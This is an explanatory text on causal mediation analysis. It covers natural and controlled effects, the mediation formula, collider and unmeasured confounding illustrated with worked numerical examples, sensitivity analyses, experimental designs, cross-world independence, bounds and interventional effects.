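Researchers can usually deal with a confounder by measuring it and comparing people who have the same value. This does not work for natural effects if the treatment affects the confounder. For example, in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation*, the treatment is resuscitation by bystanders after cardiac arrest, and the mediator is whether the patient's circulation returns before they reach hospital. Heart rhythm may affect both the return of circulation and the patient's recovery,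 but ambulance crews record it only after chest compressions have begun, and the compressions may have changed it.

The mixture Y(1, M(0)) then involves two heart rhythms. The patient's recovery reflects their rhythm with compressions, while their mediator has the value it would take without compressions, which reflects the rhythm they would have had without them. To know how the two rhythms are related, we would have to observe the same patient both with and without compressions. The study therefore presents its rhythm-adjusted estimates only as a conservative lower bound.

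Avin, Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2005 that when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and the outcome, natural effects are not identifiable without additional assumptions, even if researchers measure the confounder. Robins proposed one such assumption, that the treatment's direct effect on each person is the same at every mediator value. The controlled direct effect avoids the problem because it sets the mediator to a chosen value, so no outcome depends on the confounder's values under two different treatments.

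Whether the problem arises can depend on which mediator we choose. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a programme for people who have bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. Patients first learn to manage their symptoms, and a case manager then helps them to use medical services well. Researchers measure symptom management at three months and use of services at twelve. If the mediator is the use of services, symptom management is a confounder that the programme affects, and we can't learn the natural effects from the data. Such a confounder is unlikely if the mediator is symptom management, because researchers measure it so soon after the programme starts.

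### The mediation formula

With these assumptions, we can express the average of Y(x, M(x′)) in terms of observed quantities. Here x is the treatment a person receives, and x′ is the treatment that determines their mediator value. The derivation below, adapted from Nguyen and colleagues, begins with people who share the same characteristics c. Σₘ means a sum over all mediator values m.

E[Y(x, M(x′)) | c]

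1. = Σₘ E[Y(x, M(x′)) | M(x′) = m, c] · P(M(x′) = m | c). This is only arithmetic. We sort people by the mediator value they would have under x′, take the average outcome in each group, and weight it by the group's share.
2. = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | M(x′) = m, c] · P(M(x′) = m | c). This uses consistency: if a person's M(x′) is m, then setting the mediator to M(x′) is the same as setting it to m.
3. = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | c] · P(M(x′) = m | c). This uses cross-world independence, which allows us to ignore M(x′) when we average Y(x, m).
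4. = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | X = x, c] · P(M(x′) = m | c). With no confounding of treatment and outcome, people who received x can represent everyone.
5. = Σₘ E[Y(x, m) | X = x, M = m, c] · P(M(x′) = m | c). With no confounding of mediator and outcome, those among them who had mediator value m can represent the rest.
6. = Σₘ E[Y | x, m, c] · P(M(x′) = m | c). By consistency, the outcome we observe in these people is Y(x, m). By positivity, such people exist.
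7. = Σₘ E[Y | x, m, c] · P(M(x′) = m | X = x′, c). With no confounding of treatment and mediator, people who received x′ show how common each value of M(x′) is.
8. = Σₘ E[Y | x, m, c] · P(m | x′, c). By consistency, the mediator we observe in these people is M(x′). Positivity is needed again, so that some people with characteristics c received x′.

Finally, we average over the characteristics in the population:

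E[Y(x, M(x′))] = Σ_c Σₘ E[Y | x, m, c] · P(m | x′, c) · P(c)

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that statisticians often call this result the mediation formula. The formula doesn't assume that relationships are linear or that there are no interactions, so it also works where the regression methods fail.

Imai and colleagues reach the same formula without listing cross-world independence as a separate assumption. They apply mediator ignorability twice, once to outcomes under the treatment that people did not receive, which serves the same purpose as line 3, and once to outcomes under the treatment that they did receive, as in line 5.

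The pupils in the smoking study show how the formula works in practice. To estimate the average of Y(1, M(0)), we take smoking rates from pupils who had the lessons: 55.6 percent for those who intended to smoke and 9.8 percent for the others. We weight these by how common each intention was among pupils without lessons, 17.0 and 83.0 percent:

0.170 × 0.556 + 0.830 × 0.098 = 0.176

The actual smoking rates were 22.4 percent without lessons and 14.8 percent with them. The natural direct effect is therefore 17.6 − 22.4 = −4.8 percentage points, and the total indirect effect is 14.8 − 17.6 = −2.8 points.

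This calculation leaves C empty, so it assumes that nothing affects both the intention to smoke and smoking itself. If the researchers had recorded before the lessons whether each pupil's friends smoked, they could have done the calculation separately for pupils with and without such friends. They would then have averaged the two results, weighting each by the proportion of pupils in that group, which is P(c) in the formula.

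### Can we randomise the mediator too?

An experiment can randomise the mediator as well as the treatment, but *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* points out that this hides part of what we want to know. If a coin toss decides who takes aspirin, we can no longer see how much aspirin the drug leads people to take.

Pearl showed in 2001 that two experiments can solve this problem. The first randomises both the treatment and the mediator, and reveals the average of Y(x, m) for each combination. The second randomises only the treatment, and reveals how the mediator responds. Combining them gives the natural direct effect:

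NDE = Σ_c Σₘ (E[Y(1, m) | c] − E[Y(0, m) | c]) · P(M(0) = m | c) · P(c)

The experiments make the assumptions about confounding in lines 4, 5 and 7 unnecessary, but Pearl's theorem still requires cross-world independence (line 3). The experiments are also possible only if researchers can set the mediator. They can do this when the mediator is a drug such as aspirin, which a doctor can prescribe, but not when it is a student's level of concern about public order, which nobody can directly assign.

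Pearl's theorem for nonexperimental data still requires cross-world independence, but it replaces each experiment with any valid way of computing the same quantity from observational data. This is more flexible than sequential ignorability. For example, researchers may adjust for one set of characteristics when studying how the treatment affects the mediator, and for another when studying the outcome.

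Researchers disagree about how much this flexibility matters. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) calls conditions like those of Imai and colleagues "overly stringent", and in 2014 Pearl argued that they could be relaxed substantially. Imai and colleagues consider the difference only technical in practice. They show that the two sets of assumptions are equivalent if researchers randomise the treatment and want both versions of the indirect effect. So Pearl's conditions would not make the problem of ideology any easier in a study like the newscast experiment.

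They also disagree about which assumptions are easier to judge. Imai and colleagues find it simpler to ask whether the mediator is as good as random among people with the same treatment and characteristics. Pearl thinks researchers can meaningfully defend such independence claims only by drawing a causal graph. They then delete every arrow that leaves the treatment or the mediator and check whether adjusting for C blocks all remaining connections between mediator and outcome. C may not include anything that the treatment or the mediator affects.

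In the newscast experiment, ideology still connects concern with tolerance after we delete those arrows, so C must include it. If the public-order story also frightened students, and their fear affected both concern and tolerance, then fear would connect the two as well. The graph would then fail the test, because C cannot include anything the story affects.

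## What happens when something unmeasured affects both mediator and outcome?

In the newscast experiment, ideology may have affected both the students' concern about public order and their tolerance of the Klan. If nobody measures such a variable, a mediation analysis can produce estimates of direct and indirect effects that do not exist.

### An example in which every effect is zero

Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide who gets a leaflet recommending vitamin pills (X). The mediator M is whether a person takes the pills, and the outcome Y is whether that person is in good health ten years later. Half the people take an interest in their health (U = 1) and half do not (U = 0), but the researchers don't record this. In this invented population:

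P(M = 1) = 0.1 + 0.4X + 0.4U

P(Y = 1) = 0.2 + 0.5U

The leaflet and an interest in health both make people more likely to take the pills. But the second equation contains only U, so neither the leaflet nor the pills affect health. The total, direct and indirect effects of the leaflet on health are all zero.

Take 1,000 people without the leaflet. Of the 500 who have no interest in health, 50 take the pills, as do 250 of the 500 who have one. Of these 300 pill-takers, 50 × 0.2 + 250 × 0.7 = 185 end up healthy. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

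| | People | Interested in health | Healthy | Share healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leaflet, no pills | 700 | 250 | 265 | 37.9% |
| No leaflet, pills | 300 | 250 | 185 | 61.7% |
| Leaflet, no pills | 300 | 50 | 85 | 28.3% |
| Leaflet, pills | 700 | 450 | 365 | 52.1% |

The researchers see everything here except the column for interest in health. In both halves of the trial, 450 of 1,000 people are healthy, so they correctly find a total effect of zero. To split it, they use the mediation formula, which combines the health of people who got the leaflet with the pill-taking of people who did not:

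Y(1, M(0)): 0.7 × 0.283 + 0.3 × 0.521 = 0.355

NDE = 0.355 − 0.450 = −0.095

Total NIE = 0.450 − 0.355 = +0.095

The pure indirect effect is also +0.095. The researchers would conclude that the leaflet improved health by 9.5 percentage points by getting people to take vitamins, and worsened it by 9.5 points in some other way. They might believe this, since real effects can cancel, as with the contraceptive pill and blood clots. A larger trial would give the same wrong answer with a narrower confidence interval.

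If they had recorded U, they could have applied the formula separately to people with and without an interest in health. In the first group 70 percent are healthy and in the second 20 percent are, regardless of what people received or took, so both estimated effects would have been zero.

### Where the false direct effect comes from

The false indirect effect is ordinary confounding. People who take the pills are healthier because more of them look after their health.

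The false direct effect is less obvious, because the researchers randomised the leaflet. It arises because pill-taking is a collider, a common effect of the leaflet and of an interest in health. Among people who take the pills, 83 percent of those without the leaflet care about their health, compared with 64 percent of those with it, because the leaflet also persuades many people who care less. Among people who do not take the pills, the share falls from 36 to 17 percent, because those who ignore the leaflet are mostly uninterested in their health. The coin toss made the two halves of the trial alike, but when we compare only people with the same mediator value, the two groups differ in their interest in health.

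Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collider stratification bias II* that the resulting estimate does not describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one that supplied the data. So the −9.5 points are not the leaflet's effect even on some special group, such as committed pill-takers.

### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists have argued for decades over a real case of this kind. Babies whose mothers smoke are more likely than other babies to die in their first weeks. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts Yerushalmy's finding that among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked were significantly less likely to die. Above about 3,000 grams, the babies of smokers did worse. Some people took the low-birth-weight finding as a reason to doubt that smoking in pregnancy was harmful.

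*Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* credits Hernández-Díaz and colleagues with showing that collider bias can explain the paradox. Smoking makes babies smaller, but so do malnutrition and birth defects. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes VanderWeele's explanation that if a small baby's mother smoked, smoking is probably why it is small, but if she did not, there must be another cause, possibly one much more dangerous to the baby. Comparing only small babies therefore means comparing the children of smokers with a group that has more birth defects.

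The vitamin example has the same structure if X is smoking, M is low birth weight, U is a birth defect and Y is death. With that example's numbers, which are unrealistic here, smoking would appear to reduce the risk of death by 9.5 percentage points among babies of the same weight class, even though it had no effect on that risk. If smoking raised every baby's risk by 5 points, the comparison would still show a reduction of 4.5 points.

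Researchers have found similar crossovers outside smoking, when comparing twins with single babies and older mothers with younger ones. A 2025 analysis, *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?*, describes one for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that often leads doctors to deliver the baby early. Preeclampsia seems to protect babies directly and harm them through early birth, the same combination of signs as in the vitamin example. Part of the difficulty is that preeclampsia may itself affect some of the confounders.

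Some don't accept confounding as the full explanation. They argue instead that the usual death rates use the wrong denominator, and that for a given week of pregnancy, researchers should divide deaths by the number of all fetuses still at risk, not just the number of babies born that week.

### How strong would the confounder have to be?

Researchers who cannot measure a confounder can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. The sensitivity analysis of Imai and colleagues does this for the linear equations of Baron and Kenny. In those equations, e₁ is the part of the mediator that the treatment does not explain, and e₃ is the part of the outcome that neither treatment nor mediator explains. The analysis describes confounding by a single number, the correlation between them:

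ρ = Corr(e₁, e₃)

If mediator ignorability holds, ρ is zero. An unmeasured trait that pushes mediator and outcome in the same direction makes ρ positive, and one that pushes them in opposite directions makes it negative. If the treatment is randomised, each value of ρ implies a particular indirect effect:

Indirect effect = a · (s_Y / s_M) · [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here a is the treatment's effect on the mediator, and r is the correlation between mediator and outcome that remains after removing the treatment's total effect on each. The standard deviations of what remains are s_M and s_Y. The data reveal all of these. For the vitamin trial, a = 0.4, r = 0.22 and s_Y / s_M = 1.09, which gives:

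| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | +18.2 |
| 0 | +9.5 |
| 0.1 | +5.3 |
| 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −9.0 |

The true ρ in this population is 0.22, and anyone who knew that would get the right answer, but the researchers' data fit every row equally well.

A correlation between error terms is hard to picture, so Imai and colleagues also express it in terms of how much variation the confounder explains. If one trait causes all the confounding, ρ² is the share of the leftover variation in the mediator that the trait explains, multiplied by the same share for the outcome. An interest in health explains 19 percent of the leftover variation in pill-taking and 25 percent of that in health, so ρ² is 0.048 and ρ is 0.22. A confounder that explains a quarter or less of the leftover variation in each variable can therefore create the whole estimated effect.

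The newscast result is much more robust. The estimated indirect effect of −0.51 points on tolerance keeps its sign unless ρ is below −0.68. To reach that value, a single trait would have to explain, for instance, 68 percent of the leftover variation in both concern and tolerance. Ideology would probably make ρ positive, in which case the true indirect effect would be even more negative than the estimate. A commitment to civil liberties is a more plausible threat to the result, because it could make students both less worried about order and more tolerant of the rally. The 95 percent confidence interval includes zero once ρ falls to about −0.49, before the estimate changes sign.

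All this applies only to confounders that precede the treatment, so the analysis would not cover fear that the public-order story itself caused.

Ding and VanderWeele developed bounds for ratios of risks that do not require linear equations, and Smith and VanderWeele turned them into a single figure, the mediational E-value. For an indirect effect that multiplies the chance of the outcome by R, where R is greater than 1, it is:

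E = R + √(R(R − 1))

The vitamin trial's false indirect effect has R = 0.450/0.355 = 1.27, so E is about 1.9. A confounder could explain the effect away if it multiplied the chance of good health by 1.9 and differed by a factor of 1.9 between people with and without the leaflet who had the same mediator value. If one of these associations is weaker, the other has to be stronger. In the example the factors are 3.5 and up to 2.1, which is more than enough. As with ρ, someone who knows the subject has to judge whether such a confounder is likely.

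### Results that a weak confounder could erase

Many published effects are far more fragile than the newscast result. *Perceived risk of technological displacement and mental health among young workers*, published in September 2026, analyses a survey of 1,532 young workers in China. Those who thought technology might replace them reported worse mental health, and the authors estimate that 37 percent of this association runs through expecting to become unemployed. When two other mediators are analysed separately, a sense of social disadvantage accounts for 10 percent and pessimism about the family's future for 7 percent.

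The three indirect effects reach zero at ρ = −0.109, −0.105 and −0.090. A trait that explained about 11 percent of the leftover variation in both unemployment expectations and mental health would be enough to reduce the first to zero. Anxiety could be such a trait, since anxious people may be quicker to expect to lose their jobs and are likely to rate their mental health lower. The authors nevertheless take the analysis as "further support for the stability" of their proposed mechanisms. That seems much too generous, particularly as nobody randomised the workers' fear of technology either.

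Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from similar numbers, because no accepted cutoff separates a robust result from a fragile one. *The impact of individual unfair treatment on their evaluation to government performance* (2026) describes an effect that vanishes at ρ = 0.11 as moderately robust, and two that vanish at 0.054 and 0.078 as less so. *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024* cites low thresholds in warning that its mediated effects are highly sensitive to unobserved confounding.

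Lin, Bailie and colleagues (2026) are also cautious in *Assessing the Mediating Role of Internal Migration in Bushfire‐Related Changes*, which examines whether bushfires affect the number of doctors in Australian districts by causing people to move in or out. They measured exposure to fires in three ways and estimated indirect effects of −0.03, −0.001 and 0.07, none of them statistically significant. All three estimates reach zero at a ρ of about 0.10.

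Such different estimates share a threshold because the indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, the leftover correlation between mediator and outcome. Changing the measure of bushfires hardly alters the correlation between migration and the supply of doctors, so it hardly alters the threshold. The threshold therefore only restates how closely the mediator and outcome are correlated. It gives researchers a standard against which to judge the confounders they can think of, but it doesn't show whether confounding exists.

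### How often do researchers deal with the problem?

In *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, Liu, Ulbricht and colleagues (2016) examined 13 epidemiological studies and found that most had addressed unmeasured confounding in some way, though few gave enough detail about whether their assumptions held. This sample probably makes the field's practice look better than it is, because the review excluded 17 studies that used the traditional regression approach or did not formally discuss a causal framework.

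Audits that cover a wider range of methods are less encouraging. *Using Mediation Analysis to Understand How Treatments for Paediatric Pain Work* (2021) found that only 21 of 53 mediation models controlled for any confounders of mediator and outcome, and that none of the studies ran a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured ones. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* (2022) found that 72 percent of 50 health studies did not clearly report how they had dealt with this confounding. It also cites an audit by Vo and colleagues, in which 57 percent of mediation studies based on randomised trials reported no adjustment for it. Those researchers may have wrongly assumed that randomising the treatment was enough to prevent this confounding.

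*A systematic review of mediation analysis frameworks* (2025), which covers heart and metabolic disease in people with HIV, found only nine studies to assess. All nine adjusted for some confounders, but none stated the assumptions needed to identify its effects. Seven mentioned unmeasured confounding as a limitation, and two of those seven carried out a sensitivity analysis.

These audits cover different fields and count different things, so they do not show whether practice has improved since 2015. Poor reporting does not prove a result wrong, but readers of a typical mediation study in these fields would have had little way to judge how much a confounder might matter.

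### Can experiments on the mediator solve it?

In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha warned social scientists that mediation analyses of nonexperimental data are likely to be biased. They welcomed the growing use of experiments that manipulate the mediator, but thought these had serious problems too. A manipulation may also change other mediators. It may change the mediator in only some people, so researchers learn nothing about the mediator's effect in the rest. People may also differ both in how the treatment affects their mediator and in how the mediator affects their outcome.

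A later critique, *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, finds that statisticians' objections have been largely ignored, and that nearly every issue of a leading journal in social or personality psychology still contains the kind of analysis they criticised. It recommends instead implicit mediation, in which researchers add or remove parts of the treatment that are expected to affect particular mediators. With the newscast, for example, they might show the same story with and without pictures of riot police. This would test whether the pictures matter, but it wouldn't measure how much of the effect passes through concern about public order.

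Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms*, accept much of the criticism but are more hopeful about manipulating the mediator. They first show that if an experiment randomises only the treatment, and the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no, the range of possible indirect effects always includes zero, however large the sample. In the vitamin trial, the total indirect effect could be anywhere from −55 to +45 points.

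A popular remedy is to run two experiments, one showing that the treatment changes the mediator and another showing that the mediator changes the outcome. But combining their average effects can give an indirect effect with the wrong sign. Suppose the treatment raises the mediator by 3 units in half the population and lowers it by 1 unit in the other half. Each unit of mediator lowers the outcome by 1 point in the first half and raises it by 3 points in the second. On average, the treatment raises the mediator by 1 unit, and a unit of mediator raises the outcome by 1 point, so the indirect effect appears to be +1. But the treatment actually lowers everyone's outcome by 3 points through the mediator, because the effect is 3 × (−1) in the first half and (−1) × 3 in the second.

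In their **parallel design**, researchers randomly divide people between Pearl's two experiments, only one of which randomises the mediator as well as the treatment. In the vitamin example, that experiment would show that 45 percent of people are healthy in every group, with or without the leaflet and with or without the pills. The total indirect effect could still lie anywhere between −30 and +30 points, because the pills might help some people and harm others, and these effects could cancel out in the average. To get a single answer, which here is correctly zero, we must assume that treatment and mediator do not interact in any individual. The experiment can test this assumption only on average.

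The design also depends on consistency, since one experiment assigns the mediator values and the other lets them arise naturally. Imai and colleagues consider an experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Neuroscientists used magnetic pulses to change activity in part of the second player's brain. All the players wore the same apparatus and did not know whether it was stimulating them, which makes consistency more plausible. But the pulses made less difference when the offer was fair, which suggests an interaction, contrary to the design's other assumption.

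Researchers can't set someone's anxiety to a chosen level, but in a **parallel encouragement design** they can nudge the mediator towards a particular value. For example, they might ask people to write about a frightening memory to make them more anxious. The design assumes that this task affects the outcome only through anxiety and that it makes nobody calmer, though writing about feelings sometimes does.

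Imai and colleagues compared these designs on a simulated population, which they based on a real experiment about immigration news. The treatment was a negative story with a picture of a Latino man, the mediator was anxiety, and the outcome was opposition to immigration. With unlimited data, but no assumption about interactions, the designs narrow the indirect effects to these ranges, in percentage points:

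| Design | Total indirect effect (truth: 30.1) | Pure indirect effect (truth: −4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment randomised only | −17.5 to 82.5 | −64.2 to 35.9 |
| Parallel | 9.0 to 69.3 | −36.2 to 35.8 |
| Parallel encouragement | 2.6 to 71.8 | −40.3 to 35.9 |

Manipulating the mediator is enough to show that the total indirect effect is positive, but its size remains very uncertain. None of the designs shows the sign of the pure effect, which is close to zero.

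The **crossover design** uses each person twice. Researchers first assign a treatment at random and record the mediator and outcome. They then switch the person to the opposite treatment, but set the mediator to the value they recorded the first time. For someone who started without treatment, the second outcome is Y(1, M(0)), which ordinary data never contain. Researchers must assume that the first round does not affect the second.

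Research on hiring discrimination suggests a way around that problem. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés under typically white or typically African American names. This measured a controlled direct effect, because the researchers chose the qualifications. The gap in callbacks was larger for better-qualified applicants, so the size of the effect depended on their choice. Imai and colleagues propose using the real résumés of Black applicants instead and changing only the names on some of them. The résumés would then show the applicants' actual qualifications, so comparing callbacks would give the natural direct effect of race for those applicants. The researchers would send the two versions of a résumé to different employers, chosen at random, because an employer who saw both might become suspicious.

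## Why is randomising everything still not enough, and what can be estimated instead?

Randomising both the treatment and the mediator would remove confounding, but researchers still could not work out the average of Y(1, M(0)), which they need for the natural direct effect.

The crossover design could show Y(1, M(0)) in a patient, but as Robins and Greenland pointed out, everything would have to return to its original state before the patient switched treatments. That is rarely possible. A knee replacement, for example, cannot be reversed. A language model, however, can be run again from the same prompt.

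### Two populations that look the same in every experiment

Imagine two populations in which half the patients take aspirin when they are not on the drug. On the drug, each patient's aspirin use is like the toss of a coin. Nobody recovers without the drug, and with it patients recover as follows:

| | Takes aspirin when not on the drug | Recovers on the drug without aspirin | Recovers on the drug with aspirin |
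|---|---|---|---|
| Population A, one half | No | Yes | No |
| Population A, other half | Yes | No | Yes |
| Population B, one half | No | No | Yes |
| Population B, other half | Yes | Yes | No |

If an experiment randomises both the drug and the aspirin, half the patients on the drug recover in both A and B, with or without aspirin. Randomising only the drug also gives the same result in both populations. But if patients took the drug and kept their usual aspirin habits, everyone in A would recover and nobody in B would, so the natural direct effect is 100 percentage points in A and zero in B.

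A little algebra shows what the experiments miss. Let D = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) be the effect of aspirin on a patient who is on the drug. Then:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = E[Y(1, 0)] + E[D] · E[M(0)] + Cov(D, M(0))

The two experiments together determine every term except the covariance, which is positive if aspirin helps most in people who would take it anyway and negative if it helps most in those who would not. Here it is +0.5 in A and −0.5 in B. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, stress that no data, experimental or not, can show how Y(1, m) and M(0) depend on each other.

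Cross-world independence is the assumption that Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0). It makes the covariance zero, so the mediation formula gives the correct answer, 50 percent, for a population that satisfies it. The assumption is stronger than necessary, because the average depends only on the covariance.

### Two causal models

Many researchers accept cross-world independence without noticing, because it follows from a common way of reading a causal graph. In Pearl's model, each variable is a function of the variables with arrows into it and an error term, which stands for everything else that affects it:

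X = f_X(ε_X)

M = f_M(X, ε_M)

Y = f_Y(X, M, ε_Y)

Under the model's assumptions, the three errors are independent of one another, and each person's errors would be the same under either treatment, so M(0) = f_M(0, ε_M) and Y(1, m) = f_Y(1, m, ε_Y). M(0) varies between people only because of ε_M, and Y(1, m) only because of ε_Y, so they are independent.

In 1986 Robins proposed a weaker model, called the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". It requires independence only between things that can happen to a person under the same treatment. For example, among people on the drug, those who take aspirin must not differ systematically from the rest in how they would respond to aspirin. Populations A and B both meet this requirement, because aspirin use on the drug is a coin toss, but neither fits Pearl's model. Richardson and Rotnitzky explain that Pearl's model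 is a special case of Robins's, and that no randomised trial could detect the dependence between errors that Pearl's model rules out.

One practical advantage of Pearl's model is that researchers can use a graph to tell which path-specific effects they can learn from data. Steen and Vansteelandt describe the rule for doing so as fairly intuitive. The model also suits researchers who think the graph already shows every common cause, since the remaining influences on M and Y should then be unrelated to each other.

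The case for Robins's model is that scientists should make only assumptions that some experiment could, in principle, refute. Critics of natural effects add that no well-defined intervention would produce Y(1, M(0)). *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) accepts both points but still considers natural effects useful in public health. It asks researchers to defend cross-world independence separately, rather than assume it holds whenever they have found no confounders.

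### A gene that affects different things with and without surgery

Andrews and Didelez support this advice with an example in which the usual checks reveal no problem. The treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is whether an older person walks faster than 0.8 metres per second, and the outcome is quality of life. They imagine a gene that damages the knee and so slows walking. Surgery removes this influence because the gene cannot affect an artificial joint. But the gene also interferes with healing, so people who have it are more likely to have scars from surgery, which lower their quality of life.

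Among people who have surgery, the gene affects quality of life but not walking speed. Among people who do not, it affects walking speed, and quality of life only through walking speed. So the gene is not a common cause of mediator and outcome in either group. The scars are not a confounder either, provided they do not slow people down. But Y(1, M(0)) combines quality of life after surgery with walking speed without surgery, and the gene affects both. Andrews and Didelez call the gene a "cross-world confounder".

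Nobody has found a gene with all these properties, though studies suggest that walking speed and scarring each have a genetic component. To see how much such a gene could matter, Andrews and Didelez compared the true natural effects with the mediation formula's answers for 327,680 combinations of parameter values. For quality of life on a continuous scale, the errors reached 3.3 points in either direction, in a model where surgery itself could raise or lower quality of life by up to 10 points. This linear model produced no error unless the gene changed how much walking speed mattered after surgery, because otherwise the covariance is zero.

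For a yes-or-no outcome, the error was at most about 4 percentage points. This is small in absolute terms but can be large relative to the effect. In the worst case, the true natural direct effect was −5.5 points and the formula gave −1.7. More extreme parameter values produced larger errors (18 points in the article's text, 10 in its table), but Andrews and Didelez consider those values implausible for knee surgery. Cross-world confounding can therefore bias the estimate substantially, though this example required an invented gene and a strong interaction.

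### The recanting witness

Confounders that the treatment affects are much easier to find. For example, Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent a booklet of tips to 552 others. The researchers expected the workshops to reduce depression partly by helping people find work. But the workshops may also make people more confident, and confidence may help them find work and also lift their mood directly. In the graph, confidence (L) then has an arrow from X and arrows to M and Y.

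Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's result that measuring L does not solve the problem holds even in Pearl's stronger model. To see why, we write out where L enters:

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0)))

Like heart rhythm in the resuscitation study, confidence appears here with two values: mood depends on confidence after the workshop, L(1), and employment on confidence after the booklet, L(0). Statisticians call L a "recanting witness", after a witness who gives one account and then takes it back, because L needs one value on its way to M and another on its way to Y. The average is:

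E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y(1, l, m)] · P(M(0, l′) = m) · P(L(1) = l, L(0) = l′)

The sum runs over all values of l, l′ and m. If there is no other confounding, a trial that records confidence is enough to estimate the first two factors. The third is the share of people who would have confidence l after the workshop and l′ after the booklet. Each person gets only one of the two, so the trial never records both values for the same person.

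Suppose 40 percent of people would be confident after the booklet and 60 percent after the workshop. After the booklet, people find work if and only if they are confident. After the workshop, people avoid depression if and only if they are both confident and in work. Then Y(1, M(0)) is a good outcome only for people who would be confident whichever one they received. If the workshop never makes anyone less confident, these people are 40 percent of the population. If the workshop instead makes confident only those who would not be confident after the booklet, there are no such people. A trial of any size would give the same results in both situations.

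We could identify the natural effect by assuming that workshops never reduce anyone's confidence. We could also use a linear model, which implies that the workshop changes everyone's confidence by the same amount. Researchers who find these assumptions too strong can report a range of possible values for the natural effect, or estimate a different effect.

### Reporting a range

The range comes from limits on how much two groups can overlap. If 17 percent of people have one characteristic and 56 percent have another, the share with both can be anywhere from zero to 17 percent. Robins and Richardson used such limits to derive bounds for the natural direct effect when treatment, mediator and outcome are all yes-or-no.

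In the study of lessons against smoking, 17.0 percent of pupils without lessons intended to smoke. With lessons, 55.6 percent of those who intended to smoke did so, as did 9.8 percent of the others. The limits on Y(1, M(0)) are:

Lowest: max(0, 0.170 + 0.556 − 1) + max(0, 0.830 + 0.098 − 1) = 0

Highest: min(0.170, 0.556) + min(0.830, 0.098) = 0.268

Subtracting the 22.4 percent who smoked without lessons gives a natural direct effect between −22.4 and +4.4 percentage points. Under cross-world independence, the same figures gave −4.8 points. These bounds still assume no ordinary confounding, such as the influence of friends who smoke.

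In *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025) calculated bounds with and without that assumption for a trial in which infants at high risk of peanut allergy either ate or avoided peanuts. Among 530 infants whose first skin test was negative, 13.7 percent of those who avoided peanuts later had the allergy, compared with 1.9 percent of those who ate them. The mediator was whether the ratio of two types of antibody was above average.

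Under all the usual assumptions, avoiding peanuts raised the risk of allergy by 6.6 percentage points through pathways other than this ratio. Without cross-world independence, the effect could lie anywhere from just below zero to about 25 points. Also allowing for unmeasured common causes of antibodies and allergy widened the range to −32.2 to +41.3 points. Even these ranges may depend on overly optimistic assumptions about the mediator, because the researchers measured it at 60 months, the same age at which they tested for allergy.

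Andrews and Didelez recommend reporting these wide ranges because they show how much of a precise estimate comes from an untestable assumption. Readers may object that ranges this wide are of little use, and a larger sample would not make them narrower.

### Fixing the mediator

The controlled direct effect does not have this problem, and researchers can calculate it by adjusting for a confounder that the treatment affects:

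E[Y(x, m)] = Σₗ E[Y | x, m, l] · P(l | x)

Here L has only the value it takes under treatment x. We could therefore learn how much the workshops would reduce depression if everyone had a job, provided we had measured confidence and there were no other confounders. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* describes a two-step method for linear models called sequential g-estimation. Researchers first estimate the mediator's effect on the outcome, adjusting for L, and subtract it from each person's outcome. They then compare what remains between the treated and untreated groups.

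An experiment that randomises both treatment and mediator measures the controlled direct effect without any of these adjustments. But the controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. Subtracting it from the total effect gives what epidemiologists call the "portion eliminated", the part of the total effect that would disappear if everyone had mediator value m. This quantity can be useful for policy, but it doesn't measure mediation.

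*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, by Caleb Miles, shows this with an example, adapted here to aspirin. Suppose half of all patients take aspirin whether or not they are on the drug, and the drug cures everyone who takes aspirin and nobody else. The total effect is 50 percentage points. The controlled direct effect is zero without aspirin and 100 points with it, so the portion eliminated is +50 or −50 points, respectively. Yet none of the effect passes through aspirin, because the drug does not change whether anyone takes it.

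### Drawing the mediator at random

Interventional effects give each person a mediator value drawn at random from a group, instead of the value that the person would have had. Let G(0) be the mediator value of a randomly chosen untreated person with the same recorded characteristics C, and G(1) that of a randomly chosen treated person. Then:

Interventional direct effect = E[Y(1, G(0))] − E[Y(0, G(0))]

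Interventional indirect effect = E[Y(1, G(1))] − E[Y(1, G(0))]

The lottery makes G(0) unrelated to how the person would respond to it, so researchers no longer need to assume cross-world independence. They can also adjust for a measured L. In the workshop example, 60 percent of people would be confident after the workshop, and a lottery would give jobs to 40 percent, the same share who find work after the booklet. Because the lottery assigns jobs at random, 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 percent of people would be both confident and in work.

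Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti defined an early version of these effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), first presented in 2006. They compared it to standardising death rates, where researchers apply the same age distribution to two places before comparing them. In 2014, VanderWeele and colleagues introduced the version that most researchers now use.

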